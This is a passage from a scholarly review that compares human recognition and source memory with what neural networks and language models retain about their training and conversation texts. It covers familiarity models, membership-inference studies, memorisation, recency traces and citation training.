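The two networks differed most when each lure resembled one studied item. The cortical network became steadily worse as the resemblance increased, because a similar lure activates many of the same units, which raises its familiarity. In the hippocampal network, lures triggered no recall until they shared more than 60% of their features with a studied item, and recall did not reach the criterion of 0.40 until they shared more than 80%.

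Even when a lure did trigger recall, the recalled item often showed that the lure had not been studied. Suppose the network has studied "rats" and is tested with "rat". If it recalls "rats", the mismatch is good evidence that "rat" was not on the list. Studied items almost never triggered mismatched recall, so Norman and O'Reilly had the simulation reject any item that did. This improved its performance with similar lures. The rule is a mechanical version of the disqualifying monitoring that Ball and colleagues describe. Familiarity alone cannot support it, because a familiarity score for "rat" does not identify "rats" as the studied word.

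### Choosing between an item and its own lure

Familiarity separates studied items from the same lures much better if the test shows each item beside the lure that resembles it. "Rat" may be very familiar after studying "rats", but "rats" will usually be slightly more so, and the person or network only has to pick the more familiar word.

The benefit comes from the variation that the two scores share. A word that got more attention during study will be more familiar, and so will its lure. If S is the familiarity of the studied item and L that of the lure, then

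variance of (S − L) = variance of S + variance of L − 2 × covariance of S and L

The difference in familiarity between a studied item and its lure is more reliable when their covariance is larger. Suppose studied items are on average half a standard deviation more familiar than their lures, whatever the covariance. With a criterion halfway between the averages, yes-or-no answers would be right 60% of the time. A choice between a studied item and the lure of some other item would be right 64% of the time. A choice between an item and its own lure would be right 72% of the time if their familiarity had a correlation of 0.62, and 87% of the time if the correlation were 0.9.

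The value of 0.62 comes from a simulation in which Norman and O'Reilly made some items much better learned than others. In their basic network the value was 0.27, because most of the variation came from the random starting connections, which affect an item and its lure separately. They argue that this noise would be negligible in a brain-sized network.

The pairing did not help the hippocampal network. When the lure belongs to a different item, the network has two chances to answer correctly, because it may recall the studied item or reject the lure because of a mismatch. When the lure belongs to the studied item, recall and rejection tend to succeed or fail together.

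If this is right, a person with familiarity but little recollection should have trouble with similar lures in a yes-or-no test, but much less trouble when choosing between an item and its own lure. Norman and O'Reilly worked with Andrew Mayes and Juliet Holdstock to test this prediction on Y.R., a patient with damage confined to the hippocampus. She studied pictures of objects, such as a horse, and then had to distinguish each from three very similar pictures. She scored about two standard deviations or more below the average for healthy people in the yes-or-no test, but slightly above it in the forced-choice test. Healthy people found the yes-or-no test slightly easier, so its difficulty doesn't explain her lower score. On 15 other yes-or-no tests with less similar lures, she was on average unimpaired.

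This result comes from only one patient, who had not taken the test that would best separate the explanations, a forced choice with lures belonging to other items. But it does show that the same familiarity can look useless or excellent, depending on the comparison a test allows. For a language model, the equivalent would be to show it a paragraph beside a lightly altered version, instead of asking whether it has read the paragraph.

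### Interference and partial damage

Training on other material can damage recall while leaving familiarity useful. Norman and O'Reilly had the networks study some items many times, then tested them on the other studied items. The hippocampal network became worse at telling these items from lures because it recalled less about them, while its recall for lures was already at zero and could not fall. In the cortical network, the familiarity of lures could fall along with that of studied items, so the gap between them remained, though it eventually closed if there was enough interference or the items were very similar. Two experiments with people supported this difference between recall and familiarity.

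When Norman and O'Reilly joined the networks, removing part of the hippocampal one could impair recognition more than removing all of it. The damaged network also recalled things in response to lures, and this noise obscured a familiarity signal that was good enough by itself.

### Networks built only for familiarity

Norman and O'Reilly's cortical network also learns which features tend to go together. Other researchers have designed networks that only tell old from new. Teuvo Kohonen and colleagues proposed an early one in 1974 as an engineering solution for detecting novelty. Neuroscientists became interested later, after recordings from monkeys showed that about a quarter of the neurons in the perirhinal cortex respond strongly to new objects but only weakly or briefly when the monkey sees them again.

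*Comparison of Computational Models of Familiarity Discrimination in the Perirhinal Cortex* (Bogacz and Brown, 2003) compares several ways in which such neurons could work. In the Hebbian network, connections from the active inputs get stronger, so a familiar item at first produces a larger response, which then triggers inhibition that suppresses the activity. In the anti-Hebbian network, a descendant of Kohonen's, connections from the active inputs to the most active neurons get weaker, and those from inactive inputs get stronger to compensate. When the item returns, the neurons that responded to it before respond less.

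The Hebbian and anti-Hebbian networks perform about equally well with unrelated items, but the anti-Hebbian network does much better when items share features. Bogacz and Brown simulated networks of 200 neurons whose inputs had an average correlation of only 0.04, similar to one estimate from monkeys. The Hebbian network could distinguish fewer than a fifth as many items as it could with unrelated inputs, while the anti-Hebbian network kept almost 90% of its capacity. A simplified version of Norman and O'Reilly's cortical network did even worse than the Hebbian one. Hebbian learning probably does worse because it strengthens whatever many items have in common. In the anti-Hebbian network, the changes caused by common features tend to cancel out, which leaves room for each item's distinctive features.

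### Why a yes or no needs so little storage

*Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (Cortes, Greve and colleagues, 2007) shows where the capacity comes from by analysing a Hopfield network, a simple network in which each of N neurons is connected to every other. An item is a pattern of neurons that are each on (+1) or off (−1). When the network learns a pattern, the connection between two neurons goes up slightly if they are in the same state and down if they are in different states. To test a pattern, the researcher multiplies the states of each pair of neurons by the connection between them and adds up the results. A high total means the connections match the pattern.

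After the network has learned M random patterns, the total is higher for a learned pattern than for a new one by N on average. Interference from the other patterns spreads the totals out, with a standard deviation of √(2M). The sensitivity is therefore

d′ = N / √(2M)

With 1,000 neurons and 23,000 patterns, the standard deviation is about 214 and d′ is about 4.7. A criterion halfway between the averages gives 99% correct answers. With 500,000 patterns, d′ falls to 1 and 69% of answers are correct. Cortes and colleagues treat d′ = 1 as the limit, which gives a capacity of N²/2. Bogacz and Brown (2002), in *The restricted influence of sparseness of coding on the capacity of familiarity*, require 99% accuracy and get 0.023N² for their Hebbian network. The formula for d′ also gives 0.023N² at 99% accuracy, so the two capacities differ only because Cortes and colleagues allow more mistakes.

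Recall capacity grows much more slowly. For networks that restore whole patterns, Bogacz and Brown use a standard estimate of 0.145N/(4a), where a is the proportion of neurons that are active in each pattern. The following table uses a = 0.1, which favours recall:

| Neurons (N) | Connections (about N²) | Patterns recognised, 99% correct | Patterns recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90,000 | 2,070 | 109 |
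| 1,000 | 1 million | 23,000 | 363 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 2.3 million | 3,625 |

Making the network ten times larger lets it recognise a hundred times as many patterns but recall only ten times as many. To recall a pattern, the network has to get the state of every neuron right, rather than the single answer that recognition requires.

A network can recognise many more patterns than it can recall because recognising a pattern takes only a yes-or-no answer, or about one bit. Recognition does not extract more information from the connections. With 1,000 neurons, half of them active, a network can recall an estimated 73 patterns of 1,000 on-or-off values each, which is about 73,000 bits. The same network can recognise about 23,000 patterns, which is only about 23,000 bits.

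The same connections can also support both recognition and recall. A Hopfield network that holds only a few patterns can restore one of them from a fragment. As it learns more patterns, it loses this ability long before it loses the ability to tell old patterns from new ones. Recognition without recall can therefore result from storing too much in an ordinary memory network, without a special design like the cortical network's.

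These formulas assume random, unrelated patterns and noise-free neurons. Under the same assumptions, Bogacz and Brown estimate that the human perirhinal cortex could recognise about 100 million pictures with one error in a million, enough for someone who saw a new picture every 30 seconds for a hundred years. They acknowledge that noise would reduce the number and that correlated inputs would reduce it enormously for Hebbian networks.

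### Ten thousand pictures

People's memory for pictures is also very large, though nobody has tested it on that scale. Standing (1973), in *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, showed five students 10,000 ordinary photographs over five days, for five seconds each. The students then saw 160 pairs, each with one old photograph and one new one, and chose the one that looked more familiar. They made 27.2 errors on average, which is 83% correct.

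If every error was an unlucky guess, there must have been as many lucky ones. Subtracting both leaves 105.6 of the 160 pairs, or 66%, which corresponds to about 6,600 of the 10,000 photographs. By the same calculation, a group that saw 1,000 photographs retained about 770. The proportion retained fell as the lists grew, but the number retained kept rising, with no sign of a limit. Across all the lists, that number increased roughly as the number of photographs shown to the power of 0.93.

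The students only had to choose which of two pictures looked more familiar, and the lures were random photographs, not close copies. Their choices don't show that they could have described 6,600 photographs, nor do they show how often the students recollected seeing a picture. Androulidakis, Lulham and colleagues (2008), in *Computational models can replicate the capacity of human recognition memory*, think it plausible that with such a long list the students relied mainly on familiarity, because it takes less effort and may have more capacity.

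When three familiarity networks were given Standing's test with artificial patterns, all three could produce a power law, but with an exponent closer to 1 than that of Standing's students. Networks that matched people on long lists did worse than people on short ones. One possible reason is that people also recollect some of the pictures when there are only a few, which the networks cannot do.

In *Computational models can distinguish the contribution from different mechanisms to familiarity recognition*, Read, Delhaye and Sougné (2023) repeated the test with real photographs. The image-recognition network ResNet50 turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a small Hebbian or anti-Hebbian network learned these from a single presentation. After 10,000 photographs, the anti-Hebbian network chose correctly about 66% of the time, while the Hebbian network was at chance. The anti-Hebbian network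 did better than Standing's students on lists of up to 1,000 photographs. The Hebbian network was also at chance after only 40 photographs when all were of cats, as expected from a rule that strengthens common features.

Read and colleagues object that Norman and O'Reilly's cortical network learns gradually, whereas people can find something familiar after a single encounter. The objection has some force, but the network could still tell studied items from lures after one list. Norman and O'Reilly had chosen its settings to make it perform about as well as the hippocampal network.

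### From these networks to language models

A neural network can therefore have familiarity without recollection, and familiarity alone needs far less storage than memory for whole patterns. This does not settle whether language models have it, because they differ from these networks in several ways. Nearly all are transformers, which are not trained with a Hebbian or anti-Hebbian rule. The capacity formulas do not apply to their training, so multiplying a language model's billions of weights by 0.023 would not give the number of texts it can recognise.

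In some respects a language model resembles the cortical half of the theory. It learns in small steps from a mixture of material and represents similar texts in similar ways, which should make it good at learning regularities and poor at remembering single events. But some language models can reproduce long passages, whereas the cortical network cannot reproduce an item. Language models may still lack memory of the occasion on which they encountered a text, which none of these simulations tested. A Hopfield network could store a label for the occasion as part of each pattern and restore it with the rest, but only some training texts carry such a label.

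Another difference is that, in all these simulations, researchers chose a number to measure, such as the activity of the 192 most active units, and made the decision depend on it. A researcher can calculate a comparable number for a language model from how well it predicts a text, but the model's own answers need not depend on it. Norman and O'Reilly admit that they do not know how other parts of the brain would read their familiarity score. The familiarity signal can also be short-lived. In the Hopfield network of Cortes and colleagues, the difference between old and new patterns disappears after each neuron has updated about five times.

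## What a language model's weights keep of a training text

A person who has read a novel may find a page of it familiar, quote a line from it, or remember buying it at an airport. A language model could keep a graded signal that it trained on a text, the words of the text, or some information about where the text came from and when the model trained on it. Researchers have looked for all three.

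### Loss as a measure of familiarity

Training on a text lowers the model's loss on it, which is the model's average surprise at each token. If the text has T tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that text, and one that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. A low loss might therefore indicate that the model was trained on the text.

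A low loss might also mean only that the text is easy to predict. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, note that some texts are easy for any model and others are hard, whether or not they were in the training data. A low loss on a routine legal notice, for example, may reflect only the model's familiarity with such notices in general.

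A comparison model that did not train on the text can separate the two. Suppose the legal notice has a loss of 1.0 under the model of interest and 1.1 under the comparison model, while a page from an eccentric diary has losses of 3.2 and 3.8. The diary page is more likely to have been in the training data, because its loss is 0.6 lower under the model of interest, while the notice's is only 0.1 lower. Judged by the first model's loss alone, the notice would look more familiar. Subtraction removes the difficulty that both models share, much as comparing "rats" with "rat" removed shared variation in Norman and O'Reilly's simulations.

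The method needs a comparison model that has not memorised the text too, and Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* that it is hard to be sure of this. The choice of lures can also inflate scores. A popular test uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so a method can score well just by detecting which articles are about recent events. Hallinan and colleagues had versions of GPT-3.5 continue such articles from their openings and measured how much of the real text the models reproduced. By this measure, a random member would outscore a random non-member 62 to 64% of the time. They acknowledge that the difference in dates may have contributed to this result.

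### Recognition after one exposure

Random assignment avoids both problems, because studied texts and lures then differ only by chance. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, collected 6,007 sentences from blog posts that were too recent to be in the models' training data. For each run, he drew 600 sentences to study and 600 lures. He trained 19 models, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, on the study sentences one to three times. For each studied sentence, he counted the model as right if its loss was lower on that sentence than on a lure.

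After a single exposure, almost all the models scored very highly, well above people in a similar 1967 experiment. They still scored very highly when each lure was a paraphrase of the studied sentence or differed from it by one synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation", so the signal was specific to the wording, not just the subject.

Orhan also had models study strings of random words. The models could tell the studied strings from new random ones, which learning to expect random words in general would not explain. One exposure was also enough to make the studied strings less surprising to the models than new, ordinary sentences. That result alone would be weak evidence of memory for particular strings, since the models may have learned to expect random words in general.

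Recall took more training. No model came close to perfectly recalling the second half of a studied sentence from the first half after one exposure, but most did after three. Orhan then trained one model on news sentences. Its recall of the original sentences fell steeply over the first ten or so updates, while recognition lasted much longer. For strings of random words, recall soon fell to chance, but the model could still tell studied strings from new ones. This resembles the interference simulations, in which familiarity stayed useful after recall had worsened.

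Orhan chose the training settings that gave the best memory performance and tested the models immediately after they had studied only 600 sentences. These conditions favoured memory compared with pretraining, where a text competes with millions of others.

### Telling members from non-members

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this signal survives pretraining. They trained models with 10 million to about a billion weights on random halves of a large collection of web text. To judge whether a model had trained on a given text, they used 128 comparison models, about half of which had trained on it. From these they estimated the range of losses to expect for that text with and without training on it, then checked which range the tested model's loss fitted better.

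Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. If the scores form two equally wide bell curves, the AUC is Φ(d′/√2), which gives the sensitivities in the last column of this table:

| Training | AUC | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, one pass, models of six sizes | 0.547 to 0.699 | 0.17 to 0.74 |
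| A 44-million-weight model, one pass over all its texts | 0.620 | 0.43 |
| The same model, two passes over half the texts | 0.744 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 after full fine-tuning, three datasets | 0.950 to 0.993 | 2.3 to 3.5 |

The first three rows come from Hayes and colleagues. After one pass, the signal was real but weak, and it was not consistently stronger in larger models. A second pass strengthened it considerably, as one would expect of familiarity. *Hubble* (2025) reports that most detection methods also perform only marginally on the public Pythia models when members and non-members come from a random split, so the weakness is not just a result of small models or an unusual collection of texts.

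The last row comes from Ilić and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. They trained GPT-2 three times on sets of 10,000 short passages and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning. Their score uses only the tokens that the model still predicts wrongly. Fine-tuning on a passage tends to raise the probability of the right token in these cases, even if the model still ranks another token as more likely. In one dataset, the score identified 82.6% of the passages used in fine-tuning while wrongly accepting 1% of other passages. When they instead used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, the share identified fell to 1.5%.

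Weights can carry a strong familiarity signal, but a single training pass over a huge collection leaves only a weak one for the average text. Hayes and colleagues needed 128 other models to detect it. A chatbot has no such models to consult when a user asks whether it has read something.

### Reciting a text

When a model recites a passage, it recalls the words but not the occasion of training, and even exact reproduction does not always come from memory of a particular text. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied sequences for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Most of these sequences, such as software licences, appeared at least six times in the training data. Others followed a simple pattern, such as consecutive numbers, that a model could continue correctly without having been trained on that particular sequence.

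Prashanth and colleagues say that a model "recollects" the remaining memorised sequences, which are neither heavily duplicated nor obviously patterned. These sequences made up 4.49% of the memorised sequences in the smallest model and 11.34% in the largest. The term is misleading here because the test measures only whether the model reproduces the words. A person who could recite a poem after one reading but had forgotten the reading would pass such a test without recollecting anything.

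Many texts may have to be repeated for a model to retain them, because training on other texts partly undoes what it learns. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces this in the Pythia models by attributing changes in a sequence's loss to the training steps that caused them. For heavily duplicated sequences, updates from other texts often pushed the weights in an unhelpful direction, and the models forgot the sequences.

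Being able to recite a text also differs from having a detectable familiarity signal for it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text from a model and how easily they could identify it as training data, which seems odd if both depend on how strongly the model remembers the text. One possible reason is that predictable texts are easy to reproduce whether or not the model trained on them, so reproducing one is weak evidence that it was in the training data.

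### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Models can also fail to produce facts that their weights contain. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed this text and asked four questions. For the Oasis fact, two asked where the band first played, in different words, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

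The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not directly recall 26 to 34% of them. When the models could reason in writing before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12%. Calderon and colleagues compare this with having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which further effort sometimes brings back.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as able to recall it only if it answered all four questions correctly. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test and answering each question, independently. The definitions alone would make it appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to recall only 66%. Answers about the same fact are surely related, so the definitions cannot account for the whole gap, but they make its size hard to interpret.

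The comparison between recall and multiple choice is more convincing, since the definitions treat both directions alike. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the direction of the original text, and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, models did about as well or better in reverse, so they could pick out an answer they could not produce. As with Davidson and colleagues' invented facts, however, this is not quite what psychologists mean by recognition.

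The surrounding text helps the model retrieve the fact, but this is not recollection, because the experimenters supplied that text. Recollection would require the model to start from the fact and retrieve something about the text in which it had appeared. Similarly, a person who remembers a line of a song on hearing the previous one has not thereby remembered where she heard the song.

### Counting diary entries

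A model might know how much it had read about a subject even if it did not remember reading about it. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people. Each diarist had between one and eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The models were then asked to recall all of a diarist's entries in order, without making any up. For 90% of the diarists, the training data included this question with its full answer, to teach the models the task. The models were tested on the other diarists, for whom they had seen only the separate entries.

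Small models tended to recall a random number of entries, and larger ones the right number. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million weights gave completely correct answers 92% of the time, while a Pythia model with 70 million weights did so 22% of the time. The starting weights also mattered, because the Pythia model reached 46% when training started from random weights. All the models did better if each person's diary was a single document. *EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar difference, with models recalling short stories less accurately, and inventing more events, when each sentence had been in a separate training document.

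Prato and colleagues conclude from the diaries that large enough models know how much they know about a person. But every entry began with its number, as in "Tom's Diary Entry 3", so a model could recall the entries in order and stop when it had nothing for the next number, without estimating the total. When the experimenters started an answer at the second entry, the models continued with the third. The models also trained on each entry repeatedly, but the test did not require them to know how many times, which is different from knowing how many entries there are.

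### When the model learned something

Information about when the model was trained on a text is a better candidate for a memory of the occasion, because ordinary texts do not state it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained a small Llama model in six stages on facts about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf" so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Each stage covered different people but used the same kinds of questions and answers, such as when sjdhf was born. They trained the model on each stage's data five times before starting the next stage.

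They then asked the model about the strings in a new way, such as by asking what "sjdhf" meant, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. When they averaged the activations for each training stage and plotted the six averages along one direction, the averages lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training. The same direction worked for four separately trained models with different strings.

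Averages can line up even if individual cases overlap too much to tell apart. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore trained probes, simple classifiers that use the activations to decide between two stages. They trained the probes on some of the strings and tested them on others:

| What the probe or model had to decide | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Probe: was this string in stage 1 or stage 6? | over 90% |
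| The same, after 30 more passes through all the data mixed together | about 63% |
| Model itself: was this string in stage A or stage B? | 79.8% |
| Probe: which stage contained this exact training question? | about 60% |
| The same, after mixed training | about 50% |

The third row matters most for what a model could report. It comes from a version trained in only two stages, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues then fine-tuned to answer a question about which stage a string came from. It answered correctly for about 80% of the strings left out of the fine-tuning. So the model could use the information in its answers, but only after fine-tuning on other examples. Whether a model ever does this without such training is an open question.

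The trace also appeared in models from the Qwen family, with LoRA, and when the model saw every training example only once. As expected, the probes fell to chance if the data had been mixed from the start. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked whether the probes were just detecting the size of the activations or the model's confidence. Matching the two stages on such statistics lowered accuracy somewhat, but the probes still did far better than chance at most positions in the prompt.

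### Does a recency trace count as source memory?

The trace lets a model answer questions about when it learned something, as source memory does for people. But people can sometimes answer such questions from familiarity alone, as in the experiment where they studied two lists five days apart.

Two further results suggest that the model's trace is similar. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one of the earlier stages at the end, and its average moved to the most recent position, so the trace does not record when the model was first trained on a string. They also trained on one stage for 15 passes instead of five, and its average moved further in the "recent" direction. Recency and amount of training affect the same quantity, as they would if it were a kind of strength. Strings the model had never been trained on lay at the other end, beyond the oldest ones.

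On the other hand, if the direction encoded only strength, the differences between stages should have evened out during the 30 passes of mixed training, when the model saw every stage equally often and equally recently. They did not, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they have no precise interpretation of what the direction encodes. A useful test would be to train heavily on an early stage and lightly on a later one. The researchers expect a large enough difference in training to reverse the apparent order, but did not report testing this. If they are right, a model relying on the trace would confidently misdate the material it was trained on most.

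In the source monitoring framework, a recency trace could be one of the features that support a source judgment. It would not be recollection, because it does not retrieve anything else about the training stage, such as which other people the model was learning about at the time.

Ordinary pretraining also leaves a very faint trace of the order of the training texts. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a test with 40,000 samples from the training data of a Pythia model. The order in which the model had been trained on them was still detectable after another 70,000 training steps, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. The p-value is so small because the sample is large. If the test was a rank correlation across all 40,000 samples, a correlation of only about 0.09 would produce it. A trace this faint is enough to identify whose model someone has copied,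 but it is almost useless for estimating when a model was trained on a single text.

The strength of a memory also has no simple relation to its age. Hayes and colleagues found that later texts were generally easier to identify as training data, although the length of the text also mattered. But in *Pythia* (2023), the position of a text in training had little effect on whether the model could recite it. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) suggests one reason for the mixed results. Texts had a larger immediate effect early in training, but more of the effect survived towards the end, when each update changes the weights less.

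### Teaching a model to name its sources

Developers can also add a source identifier to the training text. Khalifa and colleagues did so with invented biographies, and their model failed to produce the identifier for new documents if it appeared only once, at the end. The model did reasonably well if, after answering, it recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. It seems to have linked the identifier to the document as a whole, so it had to reproduce the document to retrieve the identifier.

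Repeating the identifier after every sentence also worked. When the model answered a question correctly, it then named the right document out of 100,000 47.3% of the time. These identifiers contained pieces of surnames from the document, which could have made them easier to guess. But the model still named the right document 39.8% of the time when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, which can't be guessed from the content. Both results depended on training with several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order.

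Real documents are harder to cite. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, continued the training of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title at the end of each passage barely helped, and only 2.4% of the model's citations were correct when it answered questions about the fictional documents. The team then generated much more training text, including questions about what a given document said and questions that required answers with citations. This raised the share of correct citations to 24.4% for the fictional documents and 32.6% for the scientific papers.

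In a separate test with only the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues varied how much of a document the model had to go on when naming its title:

| Given to the model | Title added | Title added, more passes | Extra question-and-answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
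| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repetition made the model much better at naming the title of a whole document, but no better at identifying where a single fact came from. This is some evidence against the idea that source memory develops automatically once a memory is strong enough. The model needed training in going from the fact to the title.

A model could sometimes guess a document's title, because titles often describe what a document contains. This probably explains why a model without the special training got 20% of its citations right for questions based on Wikipedia, where the title is usually just the name of the subject. For the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity in meaning to each question and answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. The model still cited correctly 40% of the time when the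 correct title was among the least similar, compared with 56% when it was among the most similar. Guessing therefore helped, but the model had also learned links between facts and titles.

The model learns such a link from extra training text that states the connection many times, so the link is still not quite a record of where the model met the fact. If the developers had attached the wrong titles, the model would presumably have learned to cite those. Similarly, a woman whose sister keeps telling her that she heard a story from their grandmother can name the source correctly whether or not she remembers hearing it.

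### Is memory the right comparison?

On Tulving's later definition of episodic memory, recollection is a conscious experience, so no result about weights can show whether it occurs, and a model that named every training document perfectly might still recollect nothing. But the tests in this field seldom measure the experience itself. Process dissociation estimates recollection from whether people can follow an instruction about two lists, and researchers can give a model the same kind of test. Success would not establish conscious recollection, but the question of consciousness doesn't change how to interpret a failure, because a model that has no information about a text's origin cannot report it.

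A more serious objection is that a training step is not an episode. A person who reads a book can later remember where she was, when it was and what mood she was in, because she perceived these things at the time. A training step adjusts the weights to fit a batch of unrelated texts. The model receives the tokens but not the date, the name of the collection or the step number, so it would be odd to say that it has forgotten them.

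The experiments partly support this objection. In *Fresh in Memory*, the lasting trace was of the people in a training stage, not the individual training questions, which left only a weak trace that disappeared after mixed training. If each update left something like an episode, we would expect the reverse. Training often packs several documents into one long sequence, and Khalifa and colleagues found by accident that when the model could look back from one document to earlier ones, it linked identifiers to facts from the wrong documents. They had to block this for their method to work. A model can connect only what appears together in a training sequence, so the sequence is the nearest thing it has to an episode. It could therefore remember an article's source from a byline in the same sequence, but not from the name of a folder on the developers' servers.

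Ordinary semantic memory may be a better comparison than amnesia. Healthy adults often know the capital of France without being able to say how they learned it. Much of what a model knows is like this, since it came from many texts that said roughly the same thing. Schacter's patients, by contrast, had lost an ability they once had, and they lost track of facts they had heard only minutes before.

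The objection seems right for widely known facts but works less well for particular texts. A single exposure to a sentence from a blog post explains why a model would give "obligation" a higher probability than "duty" in that sentence, whereas general knowledge of English does not. Comparing a model's knowledge to semantic memory also does little to predict how the model will answer when asked where it learned something. Healthy people can notice that they don't remember learning a fact and say that they just know it, while the patients often gave a false origin. Whether a model resembles the healthy people or the patients depends on how it answers, and the contents of its weights do not settle that.

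## Memory for source inside one conversation

During a conversation, a model can read everything that it and the user have written, unless the conversation is too long for the context window. It can also use the computations it made while processing those words. After training, the texts and the computations are gone, and only the changes to the weights remain. A model may therefore have a record of where something in a conversation came from, even if its weights hold no such record for its training texts.

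### What a conversation keeps

In a conversation, special markers show where each turn begins and whether the user or the model wrote it, so the text has source labels that most memories lack. If someone asks a model who first mentioned *Moby-Dick*, the model can in principle find the first mention of the title and check who wrote that turn.

The stored computations are lists of numbers called keys and values. A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer computes a key and a value for that token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to decide how much each earlier token matters, then mixes the earlier tokens' values in those proportions. The software stores the keys and values in the key-value cache so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token.

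A token's keys and values depend on the preceding text as well as on the token itself. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. The cache for a question can therefore carry information about the document before it. The model could recompute all of this from the full text, but the cache stores the results.

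### Recognising words from a list

Models are usually good at recognising what is in the context window, even with lists of related words like the one that makes people remember hearing "needle". A typical list has "bed", "nap" and "tired" but not "sleep". Using lists of this kind, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The opening message contained twelve lists, and 168 further messages each asked whether a particular word had been on them. All six models recognised at least 98% of the studied words. The table shows how often they said yes to words they had not studied:

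| | Missing theme words, such as "sleep" | Other unstudied words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 20.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| The three larger models | 0 to 1.1% | 0% |

In an earlier study with the same lists, people wrongly accepted 70% of the theme words. The small Gemma model made this error less often. The small Qwen model accepted about a third of the unstudied words whether or not they fitted a theme, so its errors reflected a general bias toward answering yes.

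Larger models sometimes accept theme words they did not study. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025), GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of the theme words and 5.3% of other unstudied words, while two small open models accepted no theme words. GPT-4.1's result seems only slightly similar to human false memory, since people accept most of the theme words, although Cao and colleagues consider it highly consistent.

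GPT-4.1 made many more errors in a test with 980 pairs of invented names for objects and locations. The questions mixed studied pairs with new combinations of the same names. The model accepted nearly all the studied pairs throughout, but its false alarms rose from 13% at the start to 65% at the end, and d′ fell from 2.83 to 1.92. Each question mentioned some of the names again, which may have made every combination look more familiar. Familiarity is of little use in such a test, as in the experiments with rearranged word pairs. A model can apparently rely on something like familiarity even when the exact text is in its context window.

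False alarms also rose with the number of locations paired with each object, from 17% for one location to 53% for twenty. The 53% figure is hard to interpret because twenty objects and twenty locations allow only 400 pairs, and by Cao and colleagues' description the model had studied 400, which would leave no new combinations to ask about. But the rate had already begun to rise at three locations per object.

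### Who supplied the word

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested whether six open models could distinguish words they had been given from words they had generated. In some trials, a model received two words and had to copy the second. In others, it received one word and a blank, and had to fill in the blank with a word of its own. It then judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal".

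When asked immediately, all six models identified all of their own words. Their accuracy varied more on supplied words. Llama 3.3 got 94% of these right when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the task took several turns, but the smallest Gemma 3 model got only 48% right over several turns. Because that model labeled about half of the supplied words as its own, its perfect score on its own words is weak evidence that it could distinguish the two kinds. Miscopying explains few of these errors, since the model got only 54% right even among the supplied words it had copied correctly.

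In the delayed test, a model first worked through 10 or 20 pairs. It then saw the first word of each pair and judged where the second word had come from. In half of the runs, the model was told at the start of each new message whether its previous answer was correct.

| Delayed test | Supplied words right | Own words right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
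| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

In the first row, models score much higher on supplied words than on their own, mostly because they tend to answer "external". They gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. Most models had a d′ near zero, and one version of Gemma 3 called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. The exception was Llama 3.3, with a d′ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20.

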